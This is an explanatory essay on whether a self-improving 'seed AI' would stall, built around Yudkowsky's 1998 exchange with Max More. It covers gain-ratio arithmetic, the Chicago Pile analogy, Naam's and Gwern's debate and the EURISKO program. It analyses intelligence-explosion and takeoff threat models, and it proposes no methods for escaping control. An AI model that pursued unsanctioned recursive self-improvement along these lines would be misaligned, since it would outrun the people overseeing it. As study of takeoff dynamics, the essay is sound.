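# How a self-improving AI might stall, and how computing power affects its takeoff

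## What is a seed AI, and what would it mean for one to get stuck?

A seed AI is a computer program built to improve its own design. It starts below or near human ability, and each improvement should make it better at finding the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), coined the term, according to a glossary entry on the discussion site LessWrong. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) describes a program less intelligent than a human that would redesign itself, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it surpassed human ability.

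A year earlier, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) had argued that such a program would probably get stuck on the way. It would tune its own code until the easy gains ran out, then stay roughly where it was until programmers or better hardware helped it, or until it could design new abilities for itself. After that, it would improve very sharply. He added that the available computing power might affect this course as much as the program's design.

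### A program that rewrites itself

An AI program that makes other programs run faster might have three modules, which are parts that each supply a distinct ability. The reader works out what a piece of code does, the rewriter produces other versions of it, and the tester runs those versions and keeps the fastest one that gives the same answers as the original. These modules, and the way they work together, are the program's architecture.

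The parts depend on one another. Without the tester, the rewriter only piles up candidates that nothing can choose between. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) thought all intelligence was a system of specialized parts that need each other, and he compared the parts to organs. Losing the heart kills a person rather than making them less efficient.

Now the programmers give the program its own source code. On the first pass, it finds wasted steps in the rewriter and becomes 50 percent faster. The added speed lets it try more candidates in a night, and the second pass gains another 10 percent. The third gains 2 percent and the fourth less than half a percent. If the gains keep shrinking at that rate, the program will end up about 1.7 times as fast as it began, however long it runs. Each of these changes is a minor optimization, which makes an existing part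 faster, smaller or better tuned but adds no new ability.

At this point the program has stalled, or "bottlenecked" in Yudkowsky's terms. Each improvement leads to so little further improvement that progress nearly stops. In this toy case nothing is broken, but the tester accepts only code that gives the same answers as the old code, so it would reject a version that could do something new even if the rewriter happened to produce one.

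To start improving again, the program needs outside help, meaning anything it does not produce itself. The programmers might write a fourth module, such as a predictor that learns from past runs which kinds of rewriting tend to work. They might supply examples of good code written by people. Or they might move the program to a machine with ten times the computing power (the amount of calculation the hardware can do per second), so that the rewriter can try ten times as many candidates and find a few that the old search missed. Any of these would restart progress for a while, and then the program would need help again.

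In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set out a series of AI systems, each more able than the last to work on its own code. He expected a fairly late one to get stuck at "a superbly optimized design", perhaps with some new tricks, but not a wholly new design. It would be clever at coding but unable to do scientific research, though he allowed a real chance that it would go further. He also planned for a shortage of hardware. If a later version showed promise but was limited by the available machines, his team would rent the best supercomputer it could get for a few days. If that failed, the team would go back to research and try again when a much better supercomputer came on the market.

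The program could also escape the stall by acquiring a working model of its own architecture, one that covers what each module is for, what passes between them, and which useful jobs no module does. It could then work out that the rewriter spends most of its time on candidates the tester will reject, and design the predictor itself. The predictor would shorten every later search. The program could use the time saved to design a fifth module, which would make the sixth easier to design. Yudkowsky guessed that improvements would begin to sustain one another once an AI understood its architecture, and he named that level the Transcend Point.

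The program's progress could still be quick or slow. If it can build and test a new module in a minute, it can try more than a thousand in a day. If each trial takes a month, it can try only twelve a year, and its programmers have plenty of time to see what is going on. Writers on the subject use the word takeoff for the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They call a takeoff fast if it lasts days to months, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

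### Good, Vinge, More and the argument of September 1998

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. His thesis, as Yudkowsky restated it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the result was vastly more intelligent than any human. Good assumed a machine already smarter than its makers, so his argument does not cover the earlier period when a seed AI is still improving toward that level. A seed AI could stall during that period without contradicting his argument.

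Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its popular name. He began speaking about a "singularity" in the 1980s and published his first article on it in 1993. He used the word to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he expected progress to be faster than in any earlier technical revolution and much harder for people to understand. The economist Robin Hanson felt that conversations about the idea wandered too much to test it, so he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). An open debate followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists. Vinge took part and ranked the outcomes he thought likely. The first was a very hard takeoff. The second was no singularity at all, because people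 would never get beyond ordinary software engineering and would fail to manage the complexity.

The philosopher Max More was one of the thirteen. He had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he doubted that it would lead straight to something drastically more intelligent. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to make themselves more intelligent, and he asked why an AI should do better. An AI might think faster, but people can also speed up research by dividing the work, and he did not think speed would make a major difference without better ideas about intelligence. He expected large gains in intelligence to take years, decades or even centuries.

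Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised. It had prompted him to write a long design document for a seed AI, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which was about half complete when he announced it on 7 September. About an hour later, he sent the same list extracts from his answer to More. In it, he agreed that a self-improving AI would probably stall but disagreed about where.

More had placed the difficulty at human level, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely. An AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and exactness, and the combination would be much more useful than either alone. He gave the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him. The merged player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves checked in a fraction of a second. The AI might also have a module that did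 for programming what the visual cortex does for sight. Such an AI should be a better programmer than the people who built it, and better than it needed to be to keep improving itself.

He therefore placed the stall earlier, below human level, when a program has tuned everything it has but cannot yet invent anything. He wrote that an AI without a grasp of its own architecture "can only optimize optimizers" and needs that grasp to write new abilities or whole new designs. His one precedent was EURISKO, a program that could not program new domains for itself.

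Yudkowsky also gave a good version of More's argument. All humans think at about the same level, which may be a coincidence or may mark a barrier that stops every kind of mind. If it is a barrier, it is the natural place to expect AIs to stop. He replied that human intelligence did not build the human brain. Genes set its architecture, a much lower-level process wires the neurons, and people have never been able to rewrite either. The human plateau is therefore evidence of the limits of that wiring process, not of the limits of a mind that edits itself. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that a mind able to edit itself would do any better.

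Two claims come out of the exchange, and either could be true without the other:

- A seed AI's progress stalls before it can design new modules.
- Computing power governs how fast it improves once it can.

The program with the reader, rewriter and tester could stall badly, get past the stall, and then improve slowly because every new module needed a month of testing. Or it could learn to design modules early, with almost no stall, and still depend on its hardware at every later step. The second claim, that progress after the breakthrough depends on hardware, is narrower and firmer than what Yudkowsky wrote. He wrote that raw power "may exert as much influence on the trajectory" as architecture does, and he meant the whole trajectory. Too little power could prevent the breakthrough altogether, and some particular amount might cause a stall almost anywhere. For the period after the breakthrough,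 he mainly thought that a clumsy early AI might need an enormous machine, and that as the program became more efficient, most of that machine would become available for further growth. Later writers call this situation hardware overhang.

### The standing of the 1998 texts

Yudkowsky subtitled *Singularity Analysis* "A Series of Educated Guesses". He had some confidence that a program would stall at the architectural stage, but he called the idea that this would be the last stall before superintelligence "just a guess" and put no great weight on it. He repeatedly acknowledged that More could be right.

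Hanson asked Yudkowsky where his conclusions came from if nothing in nature improves itself in this way. Yudkowsky replied on 8 September 1998 that he had designed the system and this was how he thought it would work. He expected stalls and sudden jumps mainly because the process is unbalanced. Each gain in intelligence either is enough to produce the next one or isn't, so he expected slow, steady progress only where people were intervening or adding hardware. He allowed that a jump might be slow enough for people to watch, and he expected a long period of adding computers and adjusting the code before any breakthrough. He did not claim to be certain ("No, of course not"). The design was a half-finished document and nobody had built the system, so his forecast rested on reasoning about how it ought to behave, along with some analogies from the history of AI and from evolution.

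His later remarks about this period are much harsher. *The Plan to Singularity* soon carried a note saying that much of it had become obsolete since July 2000, when he and others founded the Singularity Institute to build a seed AI. He attributed this largely to a better understanding of seed AI. Later he described most of his old writing as "horrifically obsolete". He told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and he was doubtful about 2002 and 2003 as well. A LessWrong user who compiled a *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* considered, in their own judgement, everything on AI from before 2006 out of date.

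Whichever of these dates is used, the argument about stalling is among the work he disavowed. But the blanket disavowal doesn't explain what was wrong with it. He certainly gave up his 1998 belief that a superintelligence would discard arbitrary goals and find out for itself what was worth pursuing. But he returned to the question of how a self-improving system grows in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which treats it as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Because he has withdrawn the 1998 argument, his authority can't support it, and it has to be judged on the evidence.

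### Hand-written programs and trained networks

The seed AI imagined in 1998 was a program that people would write by hand, module by module. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough, and in 2002 he still regarded neural networks as tools that might support the early stages of an AI but could not substitute for intelligence. Present systems were built in very nearly the way he ruled out. Engineers write a fairly short program that trains a large network by adjusting billions of numbers until the network's output fits a vast body of examples or earns a high score on set tasks. The network learns to translate or write code through this training, without anyone writing a translation module. The word "module" therefore needs a looser meaning for these systems. It may mean a component of the network, such as a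 new kind of layer, a training method that gives the network a new ability, or a tool around the model, such as a store of notes that it can consult between tasks. The imagined program could test a change by editing a line of its code and running it again at once, but a system that alters its own training method may have to train another network to find out whether the change worked. That can take a great deal of computing power, so a shortage of hardware could delay the invention of new modules as well as the growth that follows it.

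## How does a self-improvement loop stall, and what can restart it?

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky explained the stall with three quantities. Power means computing power, and efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of computing power. Intelligence is roughly the product of the two, and its most important part in a seed AI is skill at improving the AI's own code.

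### Intelligence, efficiency and power

A program becomes more intelligent if it moves to a faster machine, or if better code lets it do more on the machine it has. Greater intelligence also makes the program more efficient, because it gets better at optimizing itself. Yudkowsky assumed that efficiency rises with intelligence and never falls, but he didn't claim to know how strong the effect is.

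At first, the self-improvement loop does not increase the program's computing power. In the short term, that power is constant or has a definite limit, even if the limit is the entire Internet. It rises over months through Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. It rises sharply only if the program becomes intelligent enough to improve circuit design or manufacturing itself.

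In this loop, a gain in intelligence lets the program find a gain in efficiency, which produces more intelligence on the same hardware. On a graph of efficiency against intelligence, a little more intelligence leads to a lot more efficiency where the curve is steep. Where the curve is flat, it leads to almost none, and the loop stalls. Yudkowsky noted that improvements come in discrete steps, because a program either finds a better version of some part or doesn't. The gains therefore stop at some point instead of shrinking forever.

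The other link can also fail. A program might double its speed without getting any better at finding improvements. Yudkowsky raised both possibilities when he discussed the process that wires the human brain, and they also apply to a seed AI.

From the Transcend Point onward, each gain in intelligence makes the program efficient enough to produce another gain large enough to keep the process going, whether or not it is smaller than the last. Yudkowsky also named a later level, the Singularity Point, at which the program's gains increase its power as well as its efficiency. He left open whether growth would then continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at some level far above human intelligence.

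### The gain ratio

Yudkowsky gave all this in words, but a simple sum makes it easier to see. It is an illustration and leaves out a great deal. Suppose that programmers give the program an improvement of size D, and that each improvement lets the program find another one k times as large. This number k is the gain ratio. The program follows the first improvement with one of size kD, then one of size k²D, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

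D(1 + k + k² + ...) = D/(1 − k).

At k = 0.5 the total is 2D, so the program adds as much as the programmers did. At k = 0.9 it is 10D. If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and k = 1 corresponds to the Transcend Point.

| Gain ratio k | Total after ten improvements, including the first | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25D | 1.25D |
| 0.5 | 2.0D | 2D |
| 0.9 | 6.5D | 10D |
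| 0.99 | 9.6D | 100D |
| 1 | 10D | no limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9D | no limit |

The program with the reader, rewriter and tester had a k of about 0.2, since each of its gains was roughly a fifth of the one before. It therefore added only about a quarter to the improvement that came directly from outside help. The same help given to a program at k = 0.9 would produce about eight times as much total improvement. The same increase in k also matters more when k is already high. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the total from 2D to 2.5D, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes it from 5D to 10D.

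Outside observers would also struggle to tell which side of the threshold a program was on. After ten improvements, a program at 0.99 has gained almost as much as one at 1, even though only the first will eventually stop. A program at 0.9 needs 22 improvements to get nine-tenths of the way to its final level, and for much of that time it would seem to be progressing well.

### Three ways out of a stall

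Programmers can restart a stalled program by giving it an improvement that it could not find, which is another push of size D, or they can raise k by changing how it looks for improvements. At k = 0.2, a fix that makes the program 10 percent faster eventually leads to a total speedup of 12.5 percent. If the programmers first add a predictor that raises k to 0.8, the same fix leads to a total speedup of 50 percent. The program will still stall again and need more help unless a change raises k to 1 or above.

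More hardware can do both jobs at once. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that intelligence is efficiency multiplied by power. Then k equals the slope of the efficiency curve multiplied by the power, so a program stuck at k = 0.6 would reach k = 1.2 on a machine with twice the power, provided the slope stayed the same. But if the curve is flat, k is zero on any machine, so a more powerful one would make the program more intelligent once, but the loop would still not run.

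Yudkowsky described one case in which more computing power would eventually be enough to end a stall. If human programmers were very skilled, they might build a seed AI of human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power. The AI might be no better than its makers at finding further efficiency, and it would have no spare computing power to use. It could then stay at the human level through two or three doublings of the available power. He thought it would get past that level within ten years at most, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

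The program can also spend longer on each improvement, searching further and more widely. In Yudkowsky's example, it gains ten times the effective power but runs ten times slower. A rewriter that tries a thousand candidates a night could spend ten nights trying ten thousand, and might find one that the shorter search missed. If computing power doubles every two years, the longer search gives the program today what better hardware would give it in six or seven years, but every cycle takes ten times as long.

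How much the longer search finds depends on the problem. If the program has to choose among ten options at each step of a plan, ten times the work lets it look only one step further ahead. Yudkowsky also warned that the method might not work at all if the stall had "deep reasons of architecture". The tester in the example program would still reject a version with a new ability on the ten-thousandth night, because more candidates do not change the test.

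An optimizing compiler is the extreme case. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimizing one makes those instructions run faster. It can compile its own source code to produce a faster compiler. But the faster compiler performs exactly the same optimizations, so a second pass produces the same program and no further gain. In *sustained strong recursion*, a discussion from December 2008, Yudkowsky used self-optimizing compilers to show that such a loop "can bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. More time or computing power does not help a loop of this kind.

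### Must progress be either very easy or very hard?

In his 1998 reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky based his forecast of stalls and sudden jumps on the claim that "either the going is easy or the going is very hard". He repeated the claim ten years later, in a passage quoted on the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*. He expected self-improvement either to die out quickly or to "go FOOM", meaning that the AI would become far more capable than anything else around within weeks or hours. Gradual growth would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he thought very unlikely.

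The sum above seems to support him, but only because it assumes a constant k and a single push from outside, and neither assumption has to hold. Under those assumptions, the program stops if k is 0.9, its gains grow without limit if k is 1.1, and it improves at a constant pace only if k is exactly 1.

Yudkowsky's own mathematics from 2008 gives a more general picture. When a fixed researcher works on a problem, progress y depends on the time spent, so y = F(t). When the system improves itself, the rate of progress depends on the level it has already reached, so dy/dt = F(y). What happens next depends on F. Let the program start at level 1:

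- If F(y) = y², it reaches infinity after one unit of time.
- If F(y) = y, it grows exponentially and is about 22,000 times better after ten units.
- If F(y) = √y, its level at time t is (1 + t/2)². It is 36 times better after ten units and 121 times better after twenty.

The last program keeps improving itself without stalling or exploding. Every power of y between 0 and 1, including the square root, gives this kind of growth. A real stall requires F to fall to zero at some level, as it does for the compiler. Gradual growth is therefore possible under a wide range of conditions, and calling it unlikely requires knowing something about F. Hanson made much the same point in that discussion when he replied that it was an open question which AIs would add an extra power to the growth equation.

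Continuing help from people is another source of gradual progress. If a laboratory's staff contribute improvements worth D every month and k is 0.5, total progress settles at 2D a month. The AI doubles the speed of the work but never takes off. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes this outcome, in which self-improvement only multiplies the speed of progress, alongside an explosion and gains that quickly fizzle out. This outcome is consistent with the 1998 letter, since Yudkowsky made an exception for human intervention. But it means that steady progress in a well-staffed laboratory is weak evidence of how strong the AI's own loop is.

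Yudkowsky himself became somewhat more careful about this. In *New report*, the 2013 post announcing *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked whether reinvested intelligence would "die out or blow up".

### The nuclear pile

The letter k comes from nuclear physics. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, compared a self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons from one split atom that split another. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

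On 2 December the team withdrew the last control rod in stages. At first the radiation rose after each withdrawal and then levelled off, as D/(1 − k) would suggest. After the final withdrawal, k was 1.0006 and the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. At a k of 0.9994 it would have levelled off again. Yudkowsky's point was that a very small change in the pile greatly changed its behaviour, and that someone who predicted the effect of the 57th layer from the first 56 would have been badly wrong.

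This is a good argument that a threshold can exist and be easy to miss, but a poor one for a fast takeoff, because after crossing the threshold the pile grew slowly enough for people to stand and watch. With k at 1.0006, the radiation takes about 1,155 neutron generations to double. It doubled in two minutes, so each generation took about a tenth of a second on average. The average is that long because a few neutrons emerge only after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them.

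*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a second threshold just above the one at which the reaction starts to grow. If k had been about 0.65 percent higher, the reaction could have sustained itself on the neutrons that fission releases immediately. It would then have grown too fast for anyone to stop, and the pile would have exploded. Yudkowsky's 1998 argument covers only the first threshold.

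An AI's cycle lasts as long as it takes to find, build and test one improvement. At k = 1.1, the size of the improvements doubles about every seven cycles. That is seven minutes if a cycle takes a minute, and seven months if each cycle requires training a new network for a month. At Fermi's k of 1.0006 and a month per cycle, doubling would take 96 years, so a seed AI could pass the Transcend Point without anyone noticing within a human lifetime.

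The gain ratio can also fall as the program uses up the improvements that are easiest to find. Suppose k starts at 1.5 and loses a tenth of its value with every cycle. The improvements grow for four cycles, which would look like a takeoff, then shrink once k drops below 1. They add up to about 20D, many times the initial push, but the loop still stalls. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that real systems could follow this pattern, because shortages of hardware or data, or harder problems, could make accelerating progress level off. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson wrote that when tools improve one another, the burst usually runs out quickly.

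The pile is a poor guide here because its k depended on the bricks and control rods, and more neutrons did not change it. In a self-improving program, every improvement changes both the program and the stock of improvements left to find. Yudkowsky called the comparison inexact because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each step needs a new invention, so k can only be a coarse average. One reader commented under the post that Fermi had a precise mechanism and predictions he could check, while Yudkowsky had no model to quantify his. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* concedes that people cannot model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood his pile. Researchers have since tried to measure a related quantity, the returns to software research (r), which also has a threshold at 1, as *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains.

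### Naam's objection and Gwern's reply

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (early 2014), the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam gave a reason to expect k to be below 1. He argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Even the fastest approximate methods in computational chemistry need four times the work for twice the number of atoms. If designing a mind is like that, the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence wanted, so a designer of capacity 2 can build only a mind of intelligence 1.41, the square root of 2.

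In the original version of the post, Naam concluded that the AI would build a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. He later corrected the calculation. A human team of capacity 1 that has built an AI of intelligence 2 can do a job of difficulty 4. The AI has twice the team's capacity and can do a job of difficulty 8, so it builds a successor of intelligence 2.83, about 40 percent better than itself. The next one is 19 percent better, and the series approaches 4, twice the level of the first AI. Measured in doublings, each step is half the size of the one before it, so the gain ratio k is 0.5.

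Naam concluded that there would be no takeoff unless the difficulty rose in proportion to intelligence, or very nearly so. His real-world example was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those processors to design the next ones. Despite this feedback, the time between doublings stayed roughly constant.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI can't do worse than its own level, because it can always copy itself. This refutes the 70 percent figure but not the corrected version. A better reply in the same essay is that the process only has to end above human level for the argument to hold. Neither Good nor Vinge required endless growth.

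Naam's own model supports this. With the same starting point, the series ends at 4 times the team's level if difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, at 8 times if the power is 1.5, and at 2,048 times if it is 1.1. All three series converge, so Naam would count none of them as a takeoff, but the AI in the last one would end up far more intelligent than its makers. The result therefore depends heavily on the power, and Naam chose his value by analogy with chemistry. Another novelist, William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilizations, in which nobody knows the values precisely enough to calculate the answer.

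Gwern also pointed out that Naam gives the AI a fixed amount of computation for each step. The same relation can be restated as each doubling of intelligence requiring more computation than the last. Intelligence then need not converge to a limit, provided the AI can keep getting more computation. Naam had allowed for hardware that the AI designs for itself, but not for the general progress of Moore's Law. Gwern's reply is sound, but it relies on adding more machines, so a seed AI confined to the computer it started on could still stall as Naam described.

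A further reply is that small advantages add up. Gwern calculated that the best chess program of 2016 would beat Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94 percent of single games and about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Similarly, a human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and although each added neuron probably helped less than the one before, humans have remade the planet. These examples counter the view that a slightly better AI would hardly matter, but they don't show that the AI could keep improving itself.

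Gwern's remaining point is that the famous results about how hard problems are mostly apply to finding exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If each added city doubles the work, a machine ten times as fast can handle only three more. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the best possible length, by giving up the exact answer and using a different kind of method. A program that can only speed up its exact solver will stall after a small gain unless it comes up with the other method.

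## Why might designing a new module be harder than optimizing an old one?

A program that optimizes one of its own modules can judge the new version by whether it does the same job as the old one in less time. A new module has no earlier version to compare it with, so the program must decide what the module is for, what it should receive from the other modules, and how to tell whether it works. This is why Yudkowsky claims that an AI must understand its own architecture before it can add new abilities.

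*The Plan to Singularity* is more specific about what a module has to contain. Yudkowsky wanted each one to let the AI represent the elements of some domain, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts bear on its goals, and invent designs that serve a goal. The predictor, the fourth module that the example program lacked, would therefore need a format for records of past runs, routines that find patterns in the failures, a link between those patterns and the goal of saving the tester's time, and a way to turn the patterns into rules for choosing candidates. Yudkowsky also suspected that in the first version of his system, two modules would work together only if the designer of one knew about the other. By contrast, someone who only speeds up the rewriter can ignore the rest of the program.

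A new module is also harder to find by trial and error because it needs several changes at once. Suppose a program needs four changes, and a random attempt at each has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. If each change helps by itself, the program can keep each one as it is found, and it needs about 400 attempts in all. If the changes are useless until all four are in place, it needs about 100 million. A designer who knows how the parts fit together can make all four changes at once.

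### The compiler that compiles itself

The self-compiling compiler from the last section shows how tuning can end after one pass. Suppose its engineers first compile its source code, S, with an old compiler that does no optimizing. The result, C1, performs all the new optimizations on other programs but is itself slow, taking 100 seconds to compile S. Its output, C2, is the same compiler in better-chosen instructions and compiles S in only 40 seconds.

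The engineers then compile S with C2. C2 follows the same rules as C1, so C3 and every later version will be identical to C2 and also take 40 seconds. Compiler engineers use this fact to check for bugs. The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, compiles the compiler three times and compares the second and third results, which should match.

The loop stops because the compiler applies the same rules however fast it runs. If a compiler instead had an hour to search for better instructions, a faster version could search further in that hour and might produce a still faster one. The example program worked this way, so its later passes brought some further gains. But such a compiler would still look only for faster ways to do the same job. Someone has to edit S to add a new kind of optimization.

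### Amdahl's law

A ceiling can also come from the parts that a program leaves alone. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the underlying argument in 1967. If one part takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. However large s becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.6 the ceiling is 2.5.

Suppose that the example program runs for ten hours, six of them in the reader and rewriter and four in the tester. If the reader and rewriter took no time, the tester would still need four hours, so the program would be 2.5 times as fast. Adding a predictor that takes six minutes and throws out nine in ten candidates before they reach the tester, without losing the good ones, would cut the tester's time to 24 minutes.

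| Speedup of the reader and rewriter | Whole program, old design | Whole program, with a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 17.9 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 20 |

The predictor's main effect is to raise the limit on the program's total speedup from 2.5 times to 20 times, which makes further tuning worthwhile again. By itself, it makes the program only 1.5 times as fast, while a tenfold speedup of the old parts makes it 2.2 times as fast.

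The program could also tune its tester, but a tester that has to run every candidate can't take less time than the candidates do. Tuning makes each part do a fixed job faster, and every such job takes some minimum time. A new design can remove part of the job. That design will have its own limit, so a program that gets past one stall by adding a module will later need another new design. Amdahl's law covers only running time, not skill at finding improvements.

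### What EURISKO could change

Yudkowsky cited EURISKO, which he considered the best existing example of a seed AI, as a precedent for this kind of stall. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built it as the successor to his program AM. AM explored mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb that suggested which ideas to try and which to keep. It stored each concept as a short piece of code, altered the code, and looked for interesting results. Starting from sets and lists, it reached numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes, but then stopped producing good ideas.

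In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat wrote that AM failed because it couldn't find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. The obvious remedy was to let the heuristics work on one another, but for years the results were terrible. Some heuristics contained more than a page of code, and an edit to a large block of code usually breaks it. Lenat gradually divided each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same editing operations began to produce useful rules.

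EURISKO could change its concepts, its heuristics, the kinds of slot that held them, and its lists of tasks. Lenat also stored its main control loop in a form the program could edit, hoping it would improve the loop, but every edit to the loop produced bugs. He blamed this partly on the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

EURISKO's edits to its control loop failed, but it did better with minor optimizations elsewhere in its own code. The programming language Lisp has a fast test, EQ, that checks whether two items are the same object, and a slower one, EQUAL, that checks whether their contents match. EURISKO found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and began swapping one for the other. Most of the swaps were useless or harmful, but a few improved the program.

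### What it achieved, and how much Lenat contributed

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, whose players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and supplied a starting fleet. The program then simulated battles, compared the winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into design rules. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the game's rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

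The work took 1,300 hours of computer time. Every 12 hours or so, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid, and rewarded ones he liked. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the win and EURISKO with 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone. The program had come up with all the innovative designs, but Lenat spotted mistakes that would have wasted enormous amounts of time. Because he stepped in so regularly, the victories are not evidence that EURISKO could have kept improving by itself.

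Chip design followed a similar pattern. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported some novel three-dimensional devices and new design rules in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. EURISKO began by combining materials and electric fields, and soon rediscovered well-known components such as the transistor. James Gibbons, the team's expert on circuits, decided that this level was too low, so the team had the program work with conduction paths instead. The program then invented a compact device that computes two logical functions at once, but it was searching in terms that people had chosen.

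In mathematics, EURISKO started with about 200 concepts and ran for about 500 hours. It evaluated another thousand concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. But it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored those fields too thoroughly, or that he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

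### Three explanations for where it stopped

Yudkowsky's explanation, that EURISKO could not program new domains, matches Lenat's description of the program, since people had to enter the basic concepts of each field before it could work in that field. But the failed edits to the control loop are a better precedent for Yudkowsky's argument, because the program had access to the code that ran it and did not understand that code well enough to improve it.

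Lenat's explanation changed over time. In 1983 he thought that a good representation, a suitable set of slots for the field, mattered even more than new heuristics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, also gave representation a crucial role. A passage from the paper, quoted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), describes knowledge acquisition as the chief bottleneck in building large AI programs and the search for a suitable representation as an equally serious part of the problem. Lenat then became convinced that an AI needed a huge store of common-sense knowledge to keep it from running out of ideas. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge largely by hand, and worked on it for the rest of his life.

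Yudkowsky thought EURISKO needed a working model of its own design, while Lenat came to think it needed to know far more about the world. EURISKO lacked both, so it can't settle which of them was right. Cyc did not become a general intelligence in four decades, which is some evidence that knowledge alone isn't enough. But Cyc wasn't a clean test, because it didn't add knowledge to EURISKO's self-editing loop to see whether the loop kept going.

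Ken Haase, who was building a discovery program called Cyrano at MIT, argued in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can build further concepts from its new ones. Otherwise it runs out of combinations of its original concepts. With 100 concepts and rules that combine two at a time, it has about 10,000 combinations to try. If it can then combine the results, the next round has about 100 million.

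AM's discovery of numbers shows how the process can break down. Its CANONIZE heuristic started from two tests, one for whether lists had the same contents and one for whether they had the same length. It produced a function that replaced every item in a list with the same token, T, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. A list of five Ts could then stand for the number five, and Lenat named the new concept "Numbers". This took AM from set theory to arithmetic. But CANONIZE could recognize only a few simple ways of grouping lists, and it found no further structure in the lists of Ts. AM never used the heuristic again because, as Haase put it, its first success had made it obsolete.

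This is useful evidence about Yudkowsky's argument because CANONIZE did make something new. In the terms of the last section, the improvement was large, but the gain ratio after it was zero. A program can therefore make what looks like a breakthrough and then immediately stall. To go further, it has to produce new parts that its own design process can build on.

### The planned stages of a seed AI

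By 1999, Yudkowsky had a plan for getting from tuning to invention. It relied on Flare, a proposed programming language that would make programs easy for software to analyse, and on Aicore, a planned series of AI systems made of modules. Many copies of Aicore would share their improvements over the Internet. He worried that they might find all the easy improvements in the first two days and nothing interesting after that. The later stages of the plan were these:

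- **Self-optimizing compiler:** The AI learns to translate between machine code and readable source code, so that it can understand and optimize every part of itself.
- **Adaptive hardware:** It learns to spread ordinary programs across chips with thousands of processors. Yudkowsky considered this helpful but not essential.
- **Aicore Three:** The modules learn how to connect to one another, so people no longer have to write the links.
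- **Ubiquitous AI:** People program computers by telling them what they want. The plan could also do without this stage.
- **Elisson:** Programmers explain the whole design to the AI, including the reasons behind it, in a form that it can use.
- **Transcendence:** Elisson redesigns itself until it is far more intelligent than a human.

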